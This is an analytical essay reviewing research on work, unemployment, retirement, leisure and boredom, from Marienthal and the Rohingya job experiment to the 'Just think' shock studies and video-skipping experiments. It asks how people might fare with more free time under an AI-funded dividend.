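Governments have sometimes shortened the working week for whole countries, which is closer to what AI might do than a change at one factory. Japan lowered its standard week in stages from 48 hours to 40, starting in the late 1980s, and South Korea went from 44 to 40 in the 2000s. Employers had to pay overtime rates for hours above the new limits. *Aggregate Impacts of a Gift of Time* (2012), by the economists Jungmin Lee, Daiji Kawaguchi and Daniel Hamermesh, compared time diaries from before and after these changes. Market work per person fell, and all of the freed time went to leisure and personal care, with no increase in housework on average.

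This looks very different from Battle Creek, where home duties took more of the time than anything else. But the Kellogg's study covered only women, most of them married and doing their housework after a factory shift. The Asian averages include men, who did little housework in either country, and people whose hours the law didn't affect. Other things also changed during the periods they cover. Japan's economy slumped in the early 1990s, for example, so the law may not have caused the whole fall in working hours.

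The largest study of companies testing shorter weeks is *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (2025), by Wen Fan and colleagues. It followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six English-speaking countries through six-month trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay. The organisations first spent several weeks looking for work they could drop, such as unnecessary meetings. Compared with 285 employees at 12 companies that kept their normal hours, people in the trials reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better health. Those whose hours fell most tended to benefit most. Better sleep and less tiredness explained part of the improvement, which suggests that people spent some of the freed time resting.

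The study's main weakness is that the organisations volunteered. A software company that suspects it could save a day a week by cutting meetings has good reason to sign up, while a short-staffed hospital does not. The employees also rated their own wellbeing, and knew that good results might help them keep the extra day off. Because the study used questionnaires rather than time diaries, it is better evidence of how people felt than of what they did on their day off.

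People do not always take the free time their employers offer. Over 40 per cent of Americans with paid leave do not use all of it, according to a Pew survey cited in the Financial Times' *Are we about to enter an age of leisure?*. The column attributes this partly to employers' expectations and workers' fear of losing their jobs. It contrasts the United States with the Netherlands, which has moved quietly towards a four-day week and has the shortest working hours in the European Union. Despite Americans' unused leave, the talent agent Ari Emanuel raised nearly $3 billion for a live-events company on the theory that AI will shorten the working week.

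### People who never had to work

Lottery winners and factory workers grew up expecting to earn a living. Collier read the memoirs of eighteenth-century aristocrats to find out how people behave without that expectation. The duc de Saint-Simon lived at Versailles, surrounded by some of the best art and theatre in Europe. He spent much of his life disputing which families could use a certain heraldic emblem and whether magistrates could wear a particular hat in front of dukes. Courtiers went to plays to see who else was there and what they were wearing. Collier found much the same atmosphere in Catherine the Great's memoirs of St Petersburg, where people constantly gossiped and competed for the favour of those in power. The historian Antoine Lilti, who studied what the hosts and guests of the famous Paris salons wrote, found that even these were mostly places for political gossip.

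These people filled their days competing for rank. This fits Keynes's view that the desire to be above one's neighbours may have no limit. Machines cannot satisfy everyone's desire for high rank, because one family can rise only if another falls.

Collier also gives a gentler, more recent example, the upper-class women whom the sociologist Susan Ostrander studied in a Midwestern city in the early 1980s. Only one of them had a job. They spent most of their time volunteering on the boards of operas, hospitals and charities, where they mainly raised money from other rich people. About a third disliked the work but felt obliged to do it. None of the women cared much whether it achieved anything, and one said she was satisfied by "that illusion of being useful". Collier describes their lives as pleasant but small, because they mixed with the same few families and did what those families expected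 of them.

Collier sees a similar pattern in a working-class Italian American neighbourhood of Boston in the late 1950s, where people had jobs but gained little status from them. They spent their evenings talking with the same relatives and childhood friends, and bullied boys who did too well at school. She argues that people who get their dignity from belonging to a group tend to police who belongs and how members behave, whereas a job lets people earn respect from strangers. The Boston example supports her case by showing that this kind of conformity doesn't require great wealth. But the neighbourhood was also poor, and the more ambitious residents had already moved to the suburbs.

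The comparison with aristocrats is harder to interpret, partly because people obsessed with rank had more reason than most to write memoirs. A nobleman who stayed on his estate and bred horses would barely appear in them. Collier also acknowledges that courtiers were born into centuries-old institutions that rewarded an obsession with rank, and that modern societies would start from a better position.

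Aristocrats' wealth was also less secure than it looks. They often got land and well-paid posts through connections at court, so intrigue was partly how they made their living. Their intrigue is therefore weak evidence of what people do when their income is safe. An equal dividend that nobody could take away would remove much of the reason to flatter the powerful. But if officials or the owners of AI companies could decide how much each person received, people would have the same reason to seek their favour that courtiers had to seek the king's.

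The comparison is weaker still because the rich had other people to do their domestic work. Saint-Simon could devote himself to hats and emblems because servants cooked his meals and cleaned his rooms, and Ostrander's women had time for their charity boards partly because their children were away at boarding school. The women at Kellogg's had no such help, and spent more of their extra time on their homes than on anything else. Most people with an AI dividend would have more in common with them than with Saint-Simon, at least until robots could do the housework.

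## Does going without work make people unhappy?

The best-known study of life without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people near Vienna. Most of its families depended on a textile factory, which shut down in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. A team of psychologists from Vienna began studying the village in late 1931. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, reported that the villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it.

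### A village with plenty of time and no money

The researchers kept a file on each of the 478 families, recorded the life stories of 62 people and asked 80 to write out how they had spent a day. They wanted to take part in village life as well as observe it, so they also handed out clothes, ran a course in pattern design and arranged free medical consultations. Some of their best evidence came from records that the villagers had kept for other reasons. Library loans fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them and had recently acquired more books. Subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper, which was fairly demanding to read, fell by 60 per cent between 1927 and 1930. A lighter paper with the same politics lost only 27 per cent of its subscribers, although it cost the unemployed more than twice as much. This evidence comes from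 only one village, but it fits the idea that undemanding media keep their audience best when people have plenty of time and little energy.

The men in particular lost track of time. Eighty-eight out of a hundred wore no watch. The researchers hid at a window and counted how often people stopped as they walked along the main street. They found that 39 of 68 men stopped at least three times, compared with 3 of 32 women. One man's entry for an hour of his morning was "In the meantime midday comes around", and he reported nothing for the next hour. Others recorded a whole hour for an errand that must have taken minutes.

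Jahoda and colleagues thought unlimited time was part of the trouble. A man who is free all day can keep putting things off until the day is over, whereas having only two free hours forces a person to decide how to use them. They compared the village men with a metalworker in Vienna who still had his job. After his shift, he finished the newspaper, talked to his wife, fetched the children from the playground and went to a political meeting.

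The women's days were still full because they had to cook, clean, mend clothes and look after children. The researchers described them as unpaid rather than unemployed. Many said they missed the factory, even though they had worked there all day and then done the housework at night. One said that the day she went back would be the happiest of her life, and "not only for the money".

It is hard to know how much of this was caused by idleness, because the villagers were also very poor. Unemployed families lived on about a quarter of normal wages. Of 41 families that recorded their meals for a week, 15 per cent ate no meat, and some people in the village ate cats and dogs. The researchers judged that 23 per cent of families were "unbroken", 70 per cent were "resigned" (they looked after their homes and children but had stopped making plans), and 7 per cent were despairing or apathetic. The families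 that coped better had a little more money. Unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month for each adult, counting a child as part of an adult, while the despairing or apathetic families had between 19 and 25.

Lazarsfeld later admitted that the team had probably never had a good sampling procedure and had devised its categories of families by intuition. The researchers may also have missed the most energetic villagers, since sixty people, most of them under forty, had already left. Many of the researchers were socialists, according to Migrant Knowledge (2020), and Clavey (2019) writes in *Resiliency or Resignation* that later readers have largely overlooked the study's political origins. But political bias is unlikely to explain the main finding, because many socialists expected mass unemployment to make workers rebel, and the team found the villagers too listless even to read the party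 newspaper.

### What a job gives besides pay

Marie Jahoda later turned these observations into a general theory. She argued that besides a wage, a job provides five "latent benefits" that aren't usually why people take it: daily structure, contact with others, status and identity, regular activity, and a share in some collective purpose. In her view, unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose these benefits. The psychologist David Fryer replied that they suffer mainly from lack of money, which prevents them from planning ahead or controlling their own lives.

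If Fryer is right, a large enough AI dividend would prevent most of the harm of going without work, but if Jahoda is right, people could still end up like the men of Marienthal even if they received their full wages for life.

Chan and colleagues describe an Australian study in which Creed and Macintyre tested both theories on the same group of unemployed people. Financial strain was the best predictor of how bad people felt. Lack of status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, but lack of social contact and regular activity did not. Because Creed and Macintyre questioned people only once, they could not rule out that depression had made some people judge their finances and their days more negatively.

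Other research supports the surprising result for social contact. In European surveys, unemployed people did not necessarily see less of their friends and family, and some studies found them among the most sociable. They did drop out of clubs and outings, apparently because these cost money. This should reassure anyone who fears people would be lonely without colleagues, though unemployed people also tend to mix with others who have no job, perhaps to avoid feeling judged.

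A more direct way to compare the two theories is to give some people a job and others the same money without one. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had fled mass killings in Myanmar. Bangladeshi law bars them from taking jobs, and they spent about eight waking hours a day on leisure, much of it napping or sitting idle. For two months, the researchers paid one group to walk around their part of the camp four times a day and tally what their neighbours were doing. The work took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. A second group got the same money just for answering a weekly survey, and a third got a small fee for answering it.

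The job raised people's scores by 0.21 on an index of standardised measures including depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth. The money alone raised them by 0.06, which was too little to rule out chance. The job reduced depression by 0.24 standard deviations. By comparison, refugees who had lost a loved one in the violence were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than the others when the study began. After eight weeks, 69 per cent of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. Most of those would even have turned down an easier task that paid about $2.50, which was as much as the average refugee had saved.

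The job's benefits only partly match Jahoda's list. People who had the job felt more valuable to their families, which is a kind of status. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that having company at work or doing work useful to the community made a difference. People also spent the rest of their day much as before. In an earlier version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues found the benefits mainly among men.

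This is strong evidence that a job can help people in ways that its pay does not. But it comes from people who had lost their homes, had almost nothing to do and could not legally look for work elsewhere. The researchers warn against applying it to other places and kinds of work. Someone with a comfortable income, plenty of hobbies and the freedom to travel might benefit much less from the same job.

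### Unhappy with life, but not with the day

The refugees' index combined how people felt with how they judged their lives, but unemployment seems to affect the two differently. Chan and colleagues conclude, from surveys that follow the same people over time, that unemployment lowers life satisfaction and mental health, that lost income does not explain all of this, and that the damage grows the longer people are out of work. Yet some researchers who measured mood over the day found little difference on average between people with and without jobs.

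The likely reason is that unemployed people spend less time on work, which many of them did not enjoy, and more on leisure. In the 1985 survey of how much Americans enjoyed different activities, television scored 0.8 points higher than paid work. Someone who swapped eight hours of work for eight hours of television would therefore raise her average enjoyment over sixteen waking hours by 0.4 points. If being unemployed also made every hour 0.4 points less pleasant, her average would stay the same.

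People judge their lives as a whole against some idea of how a life should go. An unemployed man may enjoy an afternoon's fishing and still think a man his age should have a job. If nobody expected him to have one, most of the problem might disappear. The mood studies are less comforting if the worry is that people will settle for too little, because they suggest that a person's days can be pleasant enough even when she thinks her life is going badly.

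Losing a job can also increase the risk of death. In a Danish study that Chan and colleagues cite, people who lost their jobs when a plant closed were 79 per cent more likely to die that year than they would otherwise have been, and still 11 per cent more likely twenty years later. The causes included suicide, traffic accidents and alcohol-related illnesses. Poor health is unlikely to be why they lost their jobs, because the employer dismisses everybody when a plant closes. But few people of working age die in any one year. If two in every 1,000 would have died anyway, a 79 per cent increase would bring that to between three and four.

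Denmark has generous benefits, so poverty alone is unlikely to explain the deaths. But many of these workers presumably found other jobs during the twenty years, so the study is better evidence about the effects of suddenly losing a job than about the effects of living without one.

Money still reduces the harm of losing a job. Plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who usually get more government support. Savings protected the Americans but made no clear difference in Europe, which would make sense if European benefits already provided similar protection. Within the United States, unemployment raised the risk of suicide less in states that paid higher benefits.

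Researchers disagree about whether people recover fully once they find work again. An American study with improved methods found no lasting loss of wellbeing, but a German team then used the same methods and found a loss that lasted at least five years.

### Why retired people are happier than unemployed people

Retired people also live without jobs, and most are content. In American surveys that Chan and colleagues reviewed, more than 90 per cent of retirees were satisfied with their lives. The psychologist Mo Wang tracked people as they retired and found that about 70 per cent showed little change in wellbeing. About 25 per cent felt worse at first and then recovered, and about 5 per cent, many of whom had disliked their jobs, felt steadily better. Wang found no group whose wellbeing fell and stayed low, although his data included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring.

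Several studies that used differences in pension rules to isolate the effect of retirement found that it speeds up the decline of memory and other mental abilities. Retirees also report a slightly weaker sense of purpose on average, though people who leave physically hard jobs with little freedom often report a stronger one.

How people fare without work depends a lot on whether they wanted to stop. Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees feel that they had no choice, because they fell ill, lost their job or had to care for someone. They report worse mental and physical health than those who retired by choice, even when researchers compare people with similar incomes, jobs and earlier health. Part of this gap may exist because unhappy retirees are more likely to say that their employer pushed them out. But mothers show a similar pattern. In one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted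 a job were the worst off, worse even than those who worked only for the money and would rather have been at home.

In an AI economy, a dividend would let people leave jobs they disliked, but automation would also take jobs away from people who wanted to keep them. For those people, losing work might feel more like redundancy than retirement, however large the dividend.

Expectations seem to matter as well. German researchers followed unemployed people who reached pension age and officially retired. Their income and daily routine hardly changed, but their life satisfaction rose significantly. A study of several European countries found 23 per cent less depression among people without jobs once they passed the age at which they could retire early. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that unemployed people suffer because their societies expect able-bodied adults to work, and feel better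 as soon as they reach an age when they are no longer expected to.

That is probably a large part of the explanation, but new pensioners also no longer have to apply for jobs, face rejections or satisfy an employment office. A pension is also more secure than unemployment benefit, even when it pays the same. An unconditional AI dividend would have the same advantages at any age, so it might bring some of the relief of retirement even if attitudes to work stayed the same.

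### How much work is enough?

If jobs do protect people's mental health, part-time jobs may be enough. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues used a British survey that followed nearly 85,000 people between 2009 and 2018. They compared each person's answers when out of work with the same person's answers when employed, which removes the effect of anything about the person that stayed the same. They also adjusted for household income, so the results mostly leave out the benefit of the pay.

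The table gives the gains for people who had been unemployed. The mental health scale runs from 0 to 36 and the life satisfaction scale from 1 to 7. An asterisk marks a gain too uncertain to rule out chance.

| Hours of paid work a week | Mental health, men | Mental health, women | Life satisfaction, men | Life satisfaction, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 | 1.11 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.06* |
| 8 to 16 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 0.32 | 0.10* |
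| 20 to 24 | 0.91* | 1.05 | 0.25* | 0.13 |
| 36 to 40 | 1.78 | 1.16 | 0.40 | 0.05* |

Kamerāde and colleagues conclude that the effective dose of work is about one day a week. The figures support this well for women's mental health, since working up to eight hours a week brought 80 per cent of the gain from a full-time job. For men it brought only about 62 per cent, and that estimate is imprecise, as the true gain could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2 points. Men who had been outside the labour force, for example because of illness, showed no clear improvement in mental health until they worked more than 32 hours. Women's life satisfaction hardly changed, however many hours they worked.

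People might also take a small job because they are already feeling better. The researchers checked for this and found that mental health in one round of the survey mostly did not predict working hours in the next. They also found no ideal number of hours among people with jobs.

This is some of the best evidence for Keynes's idea of sharing out the remaining work, and Kamerāde and colleagues mention his fifteen-hour week as a possibility. But the people in the survey had jobs that an employer was willing to pay for. If machines could do everything better, employers might not need anyone for even eight hours a week, and people might not get the same benefit from a job that existed only to make them feel better.

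Countries around the Persian Gulf have come closer than most to giving their citizens jobs of that kind. In 2001 most of them employed over 60 per cent of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90 per cent. Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries are happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees, which is unsurprising, since government jobs there have usually offered better pay, more security and lighter work. The comparison shows that people can be happy in an undemanding state job, but it doesn't show that they are happier than they would be with the same money and no job.

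These jobs also made citizens dependent on the state. Many young people preferred to wait for a government post rather than take a private job. After oil prices crashed in 2014, some governments cut subsidies and often responded to public anger with repression. Whoever paid an AI dividend would have similar power over the people who lived on it.

Unpaid activities may provide some of the benefits of paid work. Older people who volunteer for as little as an hour a week report better wellbeing, with little further gain beyond two hours, and they benefit more if they feel appreciated. Healthier and more cheerful people are probably also more likely to volunteer, which would exaggerate the effect. Caring for relatives has more mixed results. Grandparents who babysit now and then tend to have better mental health, while those who bring up their grandchildren full-time are often under strain.

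Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield (2021), in *Having Too Little or Too Much Time*, analysed two large surveys covering 35,375 Americans and found lower wellbeing among people with very little free time and among those with a great deal of it. In Well+Good's *Is There a 'Free-Time Sweet Spot'?*, Cassie Mogilner Holmes, one of the researchers, says that people with less than two hours of free time a day would probably be happier with more, but that extra time beyond five hours does not make people happier. She adds that a lot of free time becomes a problem when people do not spend it on things they find worthwhile. The researchers also ran two experiments, and Cooper Health's *A Matter of Time* reports that stress explains the harm of having too little time.

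The upper limit may reflect who has so much free time more than the effect of the time itself. Many Americans with more than five free hours a day are ill or looking for work, and either could make them unhappy. Americans aged 75 and over average well over the supposed limit, yet most retirees are satisfied with their lives. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers advise busy people not to give up all their obligations, because whole days with nothing planned may leave them just as unhappy. That fits what happened to the men of Marienthal, but many pensioners seem to manage such days well enough.

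### Would it be different if hardly anyone worked?

Nearly all this evidence comes from societies where most working-age adults have jobs. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their review. In an American poll they cite, 67 per cent of people said that everyone needs a job to have purpose and dignity. Anyone without a job in such a society lives among many people who think this, and might be happier in a society where people did not.

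Some evidence suggests that unemployment hurts people more when they are more strongly expected to work. A British study found that unemployment did less harm to people's wellbeing if their partner, the other adults in their household or people of the same sex in their region were also out of work. Across 29 studies, unemployment did more damage in countries with a stronger expectation that people should work. It also tends to hurt men more than women, perhaps because men face more pressure to have a job and have fewer respected roles outside one. However, a Danish study found that losing a job increased deaths more where local unemployment was high. People may feel less ashamed when their neighbours are out of work too, but they also have less chance of finding another job.

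Hardly anyone in Marienthal or the refugee camp had work, but neither case suggests that being out of work together is enough to make people content. Jahoda and colleagues thought it might have helped a little in Marienthal. They saw none of the extreme reactions that others had described among homeless unemployed people in Germany, and suggested that a close-knit village could keep going for longer. But the villagers still became resigned. In the camp, only 11 per cent of the refugees in the study had worked in the previous month, yet a part-time job still did the refugees a lot of good. However, both groups were poor and had grown up expecting to work, and a paid job may have given the refugees more status because so few people had one.

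Retirees provide the most hopeful comparison, because they have an income and most people their age don't work either. A pension doesn't replace the latent benefits of work, yet most pensioners are satisfied with their lives. Chan and colleagues' conclusion in the review that a universal basic income would fall well short of what people need, because it wouldn't replace those benefits, therefore seems too strong. Their warning fits better for workers who lose jobs they wanted while their friends keep theirs, as would probably happen when automation begins. People who still had jobs might be unhappier too, since other people's unemployment can make them worry about losing their own or stay in one they dislike.

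But retirees have worked for decades, and many feel they have earned their rest. They also have skills, friendships and habits from those years. A twenty-year-old with an AI dividend would not have those working years behind her, and the review covers no group of young people who live comfortably without ever expecting to work. The closest evidence is that unemployment seems to do more lasting damage to people who experience it young, but those people wanted jobs and could see others their age getting them.

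## What causes boredom, and do screens relieve it?

A person with a secure income, good health and no job could still be bored, as Keynes expected of people without duties. In the leading psychological theory, though, boredom depends on whether someone can pay attention to what she is doing and whether she sees any point in it. It has little to do with how many duties or free hours she has.

### Attention and meaning

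The psychologists Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson set out the theory in *Boring thoughts and bored minds* (2018). They argue that people can pay attention when the demands of an activity match the mental energy they have for it. If it is too easy their minds wander, and if it is too hard they lose the thread. An activity has meaning, in their sense, if it serves a goal the person cares about at the time. Trouble with either attention or meaning is enough to cause boredom:

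| The activity is... | It serves a goal she cares about | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Too easy for her | Bored | Bored |
| Easy, and she has little energy | Enjoys it | Bored |
| Hard, and she has plenty of energy | Interested | Bored |
| Too hard for her | Bored | Bored |

A clerk who spends all day checking invoices for a project she knows her firm has cancelled may be busy and able to concentrate, but she will probably be bored because the work is pointless. Somebody idle on a beach may be content because lying there takes little attention and she wants to rest.

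*Why Boredom Is Interesting* (Westgate, 2020) summarises the evidence. Across 14 studies with 1,364 participants, difficulty concentrating and lack of meaning each predicted boredom and were not closely related. In one experiment, people who found a ten-minute simulated air-traffic control task too easy or too hard were more bored than those who found it about right. In another, people found the same dull task less boring when it earned a donation to charity. The experiments matter because boredom itself may lead people to rate an activity as meaningless.

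On this theory, people can avoid boredom without being useful, so games of the kind Suits described could still absorb them. But the donation experiment suggests that dull tasks are more bearable when they help others, so people would lose one source of meaning in an economy where nobody's help was needed.

### What bored people do

Westgate compares boredom to pain, which is unpleasant but signals that something needs to change. Trudel, Risko and colleagues, in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point* (2025), compare boredom to the way the body regulates itself. They propose that people have an optimal level of mental engagement and feel bored when they move away from it. One of them, the neuroscientist James Danckert, had pointed out that theories about the purpose of boredom did not explain how it works (Danckert, 2023).

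If boredom prompts people to do something else, its effects depend on what they choose. Researchers have linked it to snacking, impulsive shopping, drug use, risk-taking and cruelty, but also to exercise, daydreaming and greater willingness to give to charity. Bored students tend to get worse results, and bored workers are more likely to burn out.

People who get bored easily are more likely to gamble too much or to struggle to control their use of phones and games, according to *The development of the Metacognitions About Boredom Scale (MABS)*. *Connected by Boredom*, a review of research on boredom and technology, describes how someone who keeps escaping boredom with her phone could form a habit of reaching for it at the first hint of boredom. That is plausible, but boredom and heavy phone use would also be correlated if people who bore easily simply used their phones more.

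Westgate also argues that interesting activities take effort but leave people with knowledge that makes more things interesting later, while easy, familiar activities only relieve boredom for the moment. She likens the easy ones to junk food. Someone who spends an evening learning to identify birds, for example, will notice more on her next walk, but an evening spent on a simple phone game won't make the next one easier to fill. This is one of the better arguments that if AI gave people more free time, they could fill it easily and still be worse off. But she infers it from the theory, and testing it would mean following people for years.

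### Would people rather have an electric shock than do nothing?

The best-known experiments on idleness seem to show that people find it hard to bear. In *Just think*, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) asked students to sit alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes, without phones or pens, and entertain themselves with their thoughts. On average, the students rated their enjoyment near the middle of a nine-point scale. In a version done at home, half of the 30 participants could read, listen to music or browse the web instead. Their average rating was 6.9, compared with 3.2 for those who could only think.

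In another version, students first felt a mild electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid a second one. They then spent fifteen minutes alone with their thoughts and a button that would shock them again. Among the 42 who had said they would pay, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women pressed it at least once. One man pressed it 190 times. Wilson and colleagues concluded that most people seem to prefer doing something, even something unpleasant, to doing nothing.

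Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) re-examined the same data in *Is thinking really aversive?* and disagreed. The middle of the enjoyment scale was labelled "somewhat enjoyable", so the average student had quite liked sitting and thinking. In the shock experiment, 57 per cent of the 42 students never pressed the button, and only 17 per cent pressed it more than twice. They had rated the shock as only slightly unpleasant. When Wilson's team asked the 18 who had shocked themselves why, 14 gave some form of curiosity as a reason and four mentioned boredom. Those 18 had not enjoyed thinking any less than the others. Fox and colleagues add that people told to eat chocolate for twelve minutes without stopping would probably not enjoy it much either.

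Eder and colleagues then repeated the experiment in four versions with 254 people (*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, 2022). Many participants again gave themselves painful shocks, and they chose strong ones even when they could press a button that gave a mild shock or none. Pressing that button would have been enough if they only wanted a distraction from their thoughts. Eder told PsyPost that the experiments were not designed to test curiosity fairly, so the motive is still uncertain (*People shock themselves to avoid thinking*, 2022).

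Other researchers have tested boredom more directly by changing how bored people are. In *Eating and inflicting pain out of boredom*, participants watched a documentary for an hour in one session and a single clip from it on repeat in another. They gave themselves shocks more readily during the repeated clip. According to Westgate, the clip was 85 seconds of indoor tennis, and more than 90 per cent of the people who watched it on repeat shocked themselves, 22 times on average. In a second experiment with the same design, people ate more M&Ms when they were bored. In a study of 146 people, mostly students, Yusoufzai, Vancleef and colleagues found that boredom made participants choose more shocks and stronger ones.

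Boredom therefore seems to make people seek out a shock, probably because a shock is something new. This does not show that people cannot stand their own company. It is also weak evidence about ordinary free time, when people have their books and phones.

Wilson's team also gave the thinking task to people aged 18 to 77 recruited at a church and a farmers' market. They found no detectable connection between how much these people enjoyed the task and their age, income, or how often they used smartphones and social media. This counts a little against the idea that phones have ruined people's ability to sit quietly, although phones and apps have changed a good deal since 2014.

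### When people are bored in daily life

Researchers measure how common boredom is in daily life by asking people to report what they are doing and feeling many times a day. The largest such study, *Bored in the USA* (Chin, Markey and colleagues, 2017), collected 1.1 million reports, each covering half an hour, from 3,867 American adults. Over ten days, 63 per cent of participants were bored at least once, but they reported boredom in only 2.8 per cent of the half-hours, which would come to a little under half an hour in a sixteen-hour day.

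Boredom was especially common when people were working or studying, with colleagues, or at school. These are mostly times when people have to do something monotonous or difficult and cannot easily stop. This fits the attention part of Westgate and Wilson's theory. Chin and colleagues thought their results fitted less well with theories that explain boredom only by a lack of meaning.

These results are reassuring about free time, since a shorter working week would remove some of the hours when people are most often bored. But most people in the study had fairly limited leisure. An evening off may be interesting partly because it follows a day at work, and someone with every day off would lose that contrast.

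Men, young people, unmarried people and those on low incomes were bored more often than others. Differences in how these groups spent their time explained up to a third of the gaps. *It's like your days are empty and yet there's life all around*, a study of boredom during and after homelessness, notes that researchers now find boredom falls disproportionately on poor people, although people once regarded it as an affliction of the upper classes, who did not have to work. Many of the things people do to avoid boredom cost money, as the unemployed people who gave up clubs and outings found. An AI dividend could therefore reduce boredom among the poor even as it gave them more free time.

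### Is boredom a modern invention?

Some scholars believe that boredom is a product of modern life. If they are right, a different society might not have it. The literary scholar Patricia Meyer Spacks argued in *Boredom* (1995) that it emerged in eighteenth-century England, when people began to use the verb "to bore" in its present sense. Elizabeth Goodstein, in *Experience Without Qualities* (2005), linked it to how industrial cities and the decline of religious certainty changed people's ideas about time and the meaning of their lives.

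The classicist Peter Toohey took the opposite view in *Boredom: A Lively History* (2011). He separated everyday boredom, which he thought people had always felt, from the grander sense of emptiness that novelists and philosophers write about. Ancient texts contain plenty of evidence for something like both. In the first century BC, the Roman poet Lucretius described a rich man who leaves his mansion because he is sick of being at home, races his horses to his country house, yawns as soon as he reaches the door, and hurries back to the city. Seneca wrote of people who were tired of life because each day repeated the last. The Romans called this weariness *taedium*.

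Early Christian monks had a related word, *acedia*. In the fourth century, Evagrius of Pontus described a monk in the Egyptian desert who keeps looking out of his cell to see how far the sun has moved, and feels as if the day were fifty hours long. Acedia also included a distaste for prayer and for monastic life as a whole. Evagrius blamed a demon, and a monk who thought a demon was tempting him to abandon his vows presumably did not feel quite what an office worker feels in a long meeting. This difference is the best argument for Goodstein's view.

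Even so, a new word or explanation for a feeling does not prove that the feeling is new. *Contemporary myths on boredom* rejects the idea that boredom began with modern societies, pointing out that the Romans had leisure too, but accepts that its causes and character vary from one period to another. Lucretius's rich man, who had no job and went back and forth between his two houses in search of something better, is hard to explain if boredom requires factories or smartphones.

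### Has boredom risen with digital media?

The psychologists Katy Tam and Michael Inzlicht argued in *People Are Increasingly Bored in Our Digital Age* (2024) that boredom has become more common recently, which could be true even if boredom is ancient. According to PsyPost's *Research suggests people are getting more bored*, they think digital media divide people's attention while raising the level of stimulation they expect. In terms of Trudel and colleagues' theory, this rising expectation would be like a thermostat that someone keeps turning up.

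Their American evidence comes from Monitoring the Future, a national survey of school pupils. *More Bored Today Than Yesterday?*, by Weybright, Caldwell and Schulenberg, analysed answers given between 2008 and 2017 by 106,784 pupils aged roughly 13 to 18, and found that boredom rose, especially among girls. The New Statesman (2024) put the increase at just over 1 per cent a year from 2010 to 2017, or about 8 per cent in total. The Chinese evidence covers university students, whose scores on a questionnaire about how easily they get bored rose by 14 per cent between 2009 and 2020, according to Straight Arrow News' *Digital media may be fueling a global boredom crisis*.

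The American trend is based on how strongly pupils agreed with one statement, "I am often bored". Washington State University's *Research shows boredom is on the rise for adolescents, especially girls* says the survey first included it in 2008, so the data can't show whether teenagers were more or less bored in 1998 or 1978. Pupils could also have changed how readily they call themselves bored. Neither dataset covers adults past university age, who would make up most of the people with free time in an AI economy.

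Weybright and colleagues suspected that boredom was one of several things changing together, and did not single out digital media as the cause. They noted that symptoms of depression and the desire for new and intense experiences were also increasing among American teenagers (Spokane Journal of Business' *Adolescent girls bored at higher rates than boys, study shows*). Depression could make people more bored, or something else could cause both.

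The Chinese figures run into the first year of the pandemic. In *Boredom in a Time of Uncertainty*, people surveyed during the pandemic, between March and July, reported considerably more boredom than people surveyed before it (about 0.6 standard deviations). The pandemic may have inflated the end of the Chinese trend, but it cannot explain the American rise, which came earlier. It also shows that people can be bored while they still have all their screens, although they were also worried and isolated.

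The case that phones have made young people more bored is therefore weak. But between 2010 and 2017, smartphones went from uncommon to almost universal among American teenagers. If teenagers had been bored mainly because they lacked entertainment, boredom should have fallen sharply. In these surveys it rose slightly, which suggests that more entertainment alone would not protect people in an AI economy from boredom.

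### Skipping through videos

Surveys that follow the same people through the day come closer to showing cause and effect. *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (Tam and Inzlicht, 2024) cites one in which people at work reported their boredom and phone use every hour. They were more likely to use their phones when they were bored, but reported more boredom afterwards. Using the phone may have made them more bored, or their boredom may have been rising anyway.

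Tam and Inzlicht suspected that boredom depended on how people watch videos, and tested this in seven experiments. In the first, 140 American adults watched a set of short videos for ten minutes and could skip whenever they liked. They typically skipped eight times when the videos were boring and four times when they were interesting. The researchers then asked students to predict how bored they would be with and without the option to skip. The students expected to be less bored if they could skip, and 81 per cent said they would rather have the option.

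The other five experiments measured what happened. Each participant spent one session with a single video or article and another in which skipping was possible, and then rated his or her boredom from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Participants | Boredom without skipping | Boredom with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' predictions | 231 students | 4.59 | 3.56 |
| Skipping from one video to another | 159 students | 3.26 | 3.72 |
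| Skipping within a video | 166 students | 3.02 | 3.47 |
| Watching YouTube as usual | 174 students | 2.49 | 2.74 |
| Skipping from one article to another | 178 adults, average age 40 | 2.57 | 2.58 |
| Skipping from one video to another | 175 adults, average age 36 | 2.38 | 2.40 |

Students were more bored when they could skip, the opposite of what students had predicted. In the first two video experiments, they also found the videos less absorbing and less meaningful, as one would expect from Westgate and Wilson's theory. The effects were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and even smaller on YouTube, where students were equally satisfied whether or not they could skip.

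The older participants showed no overall difference. They were more bored in whichever session came second, perhaps because they were tired of the experiment. Or, as Tam and Inzlicht suggest, people who had just skipped through several videos may have found it harder to settle for one. When they compared only the first sessions, skipping went with more boredom, but the difference was barely significant for articles and not significant for videos. They think younger people may skip differently or be more used to digital media.

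The design may also have made skipping look less useful than it is. Outside the laboratory, people skip in the hope of finding something better, but the researchers had chosen videos that were all about equally interesting. The YouTube experiment avoided this problem, but it gave students who had to stick to one video as long as they liked to choose it before the ten minutes began. They spent about two minutes on average. When they watched as usual, any searching came out of the ten minutes. Some of the difference in boredom may therefore have come from choosing more carefully.

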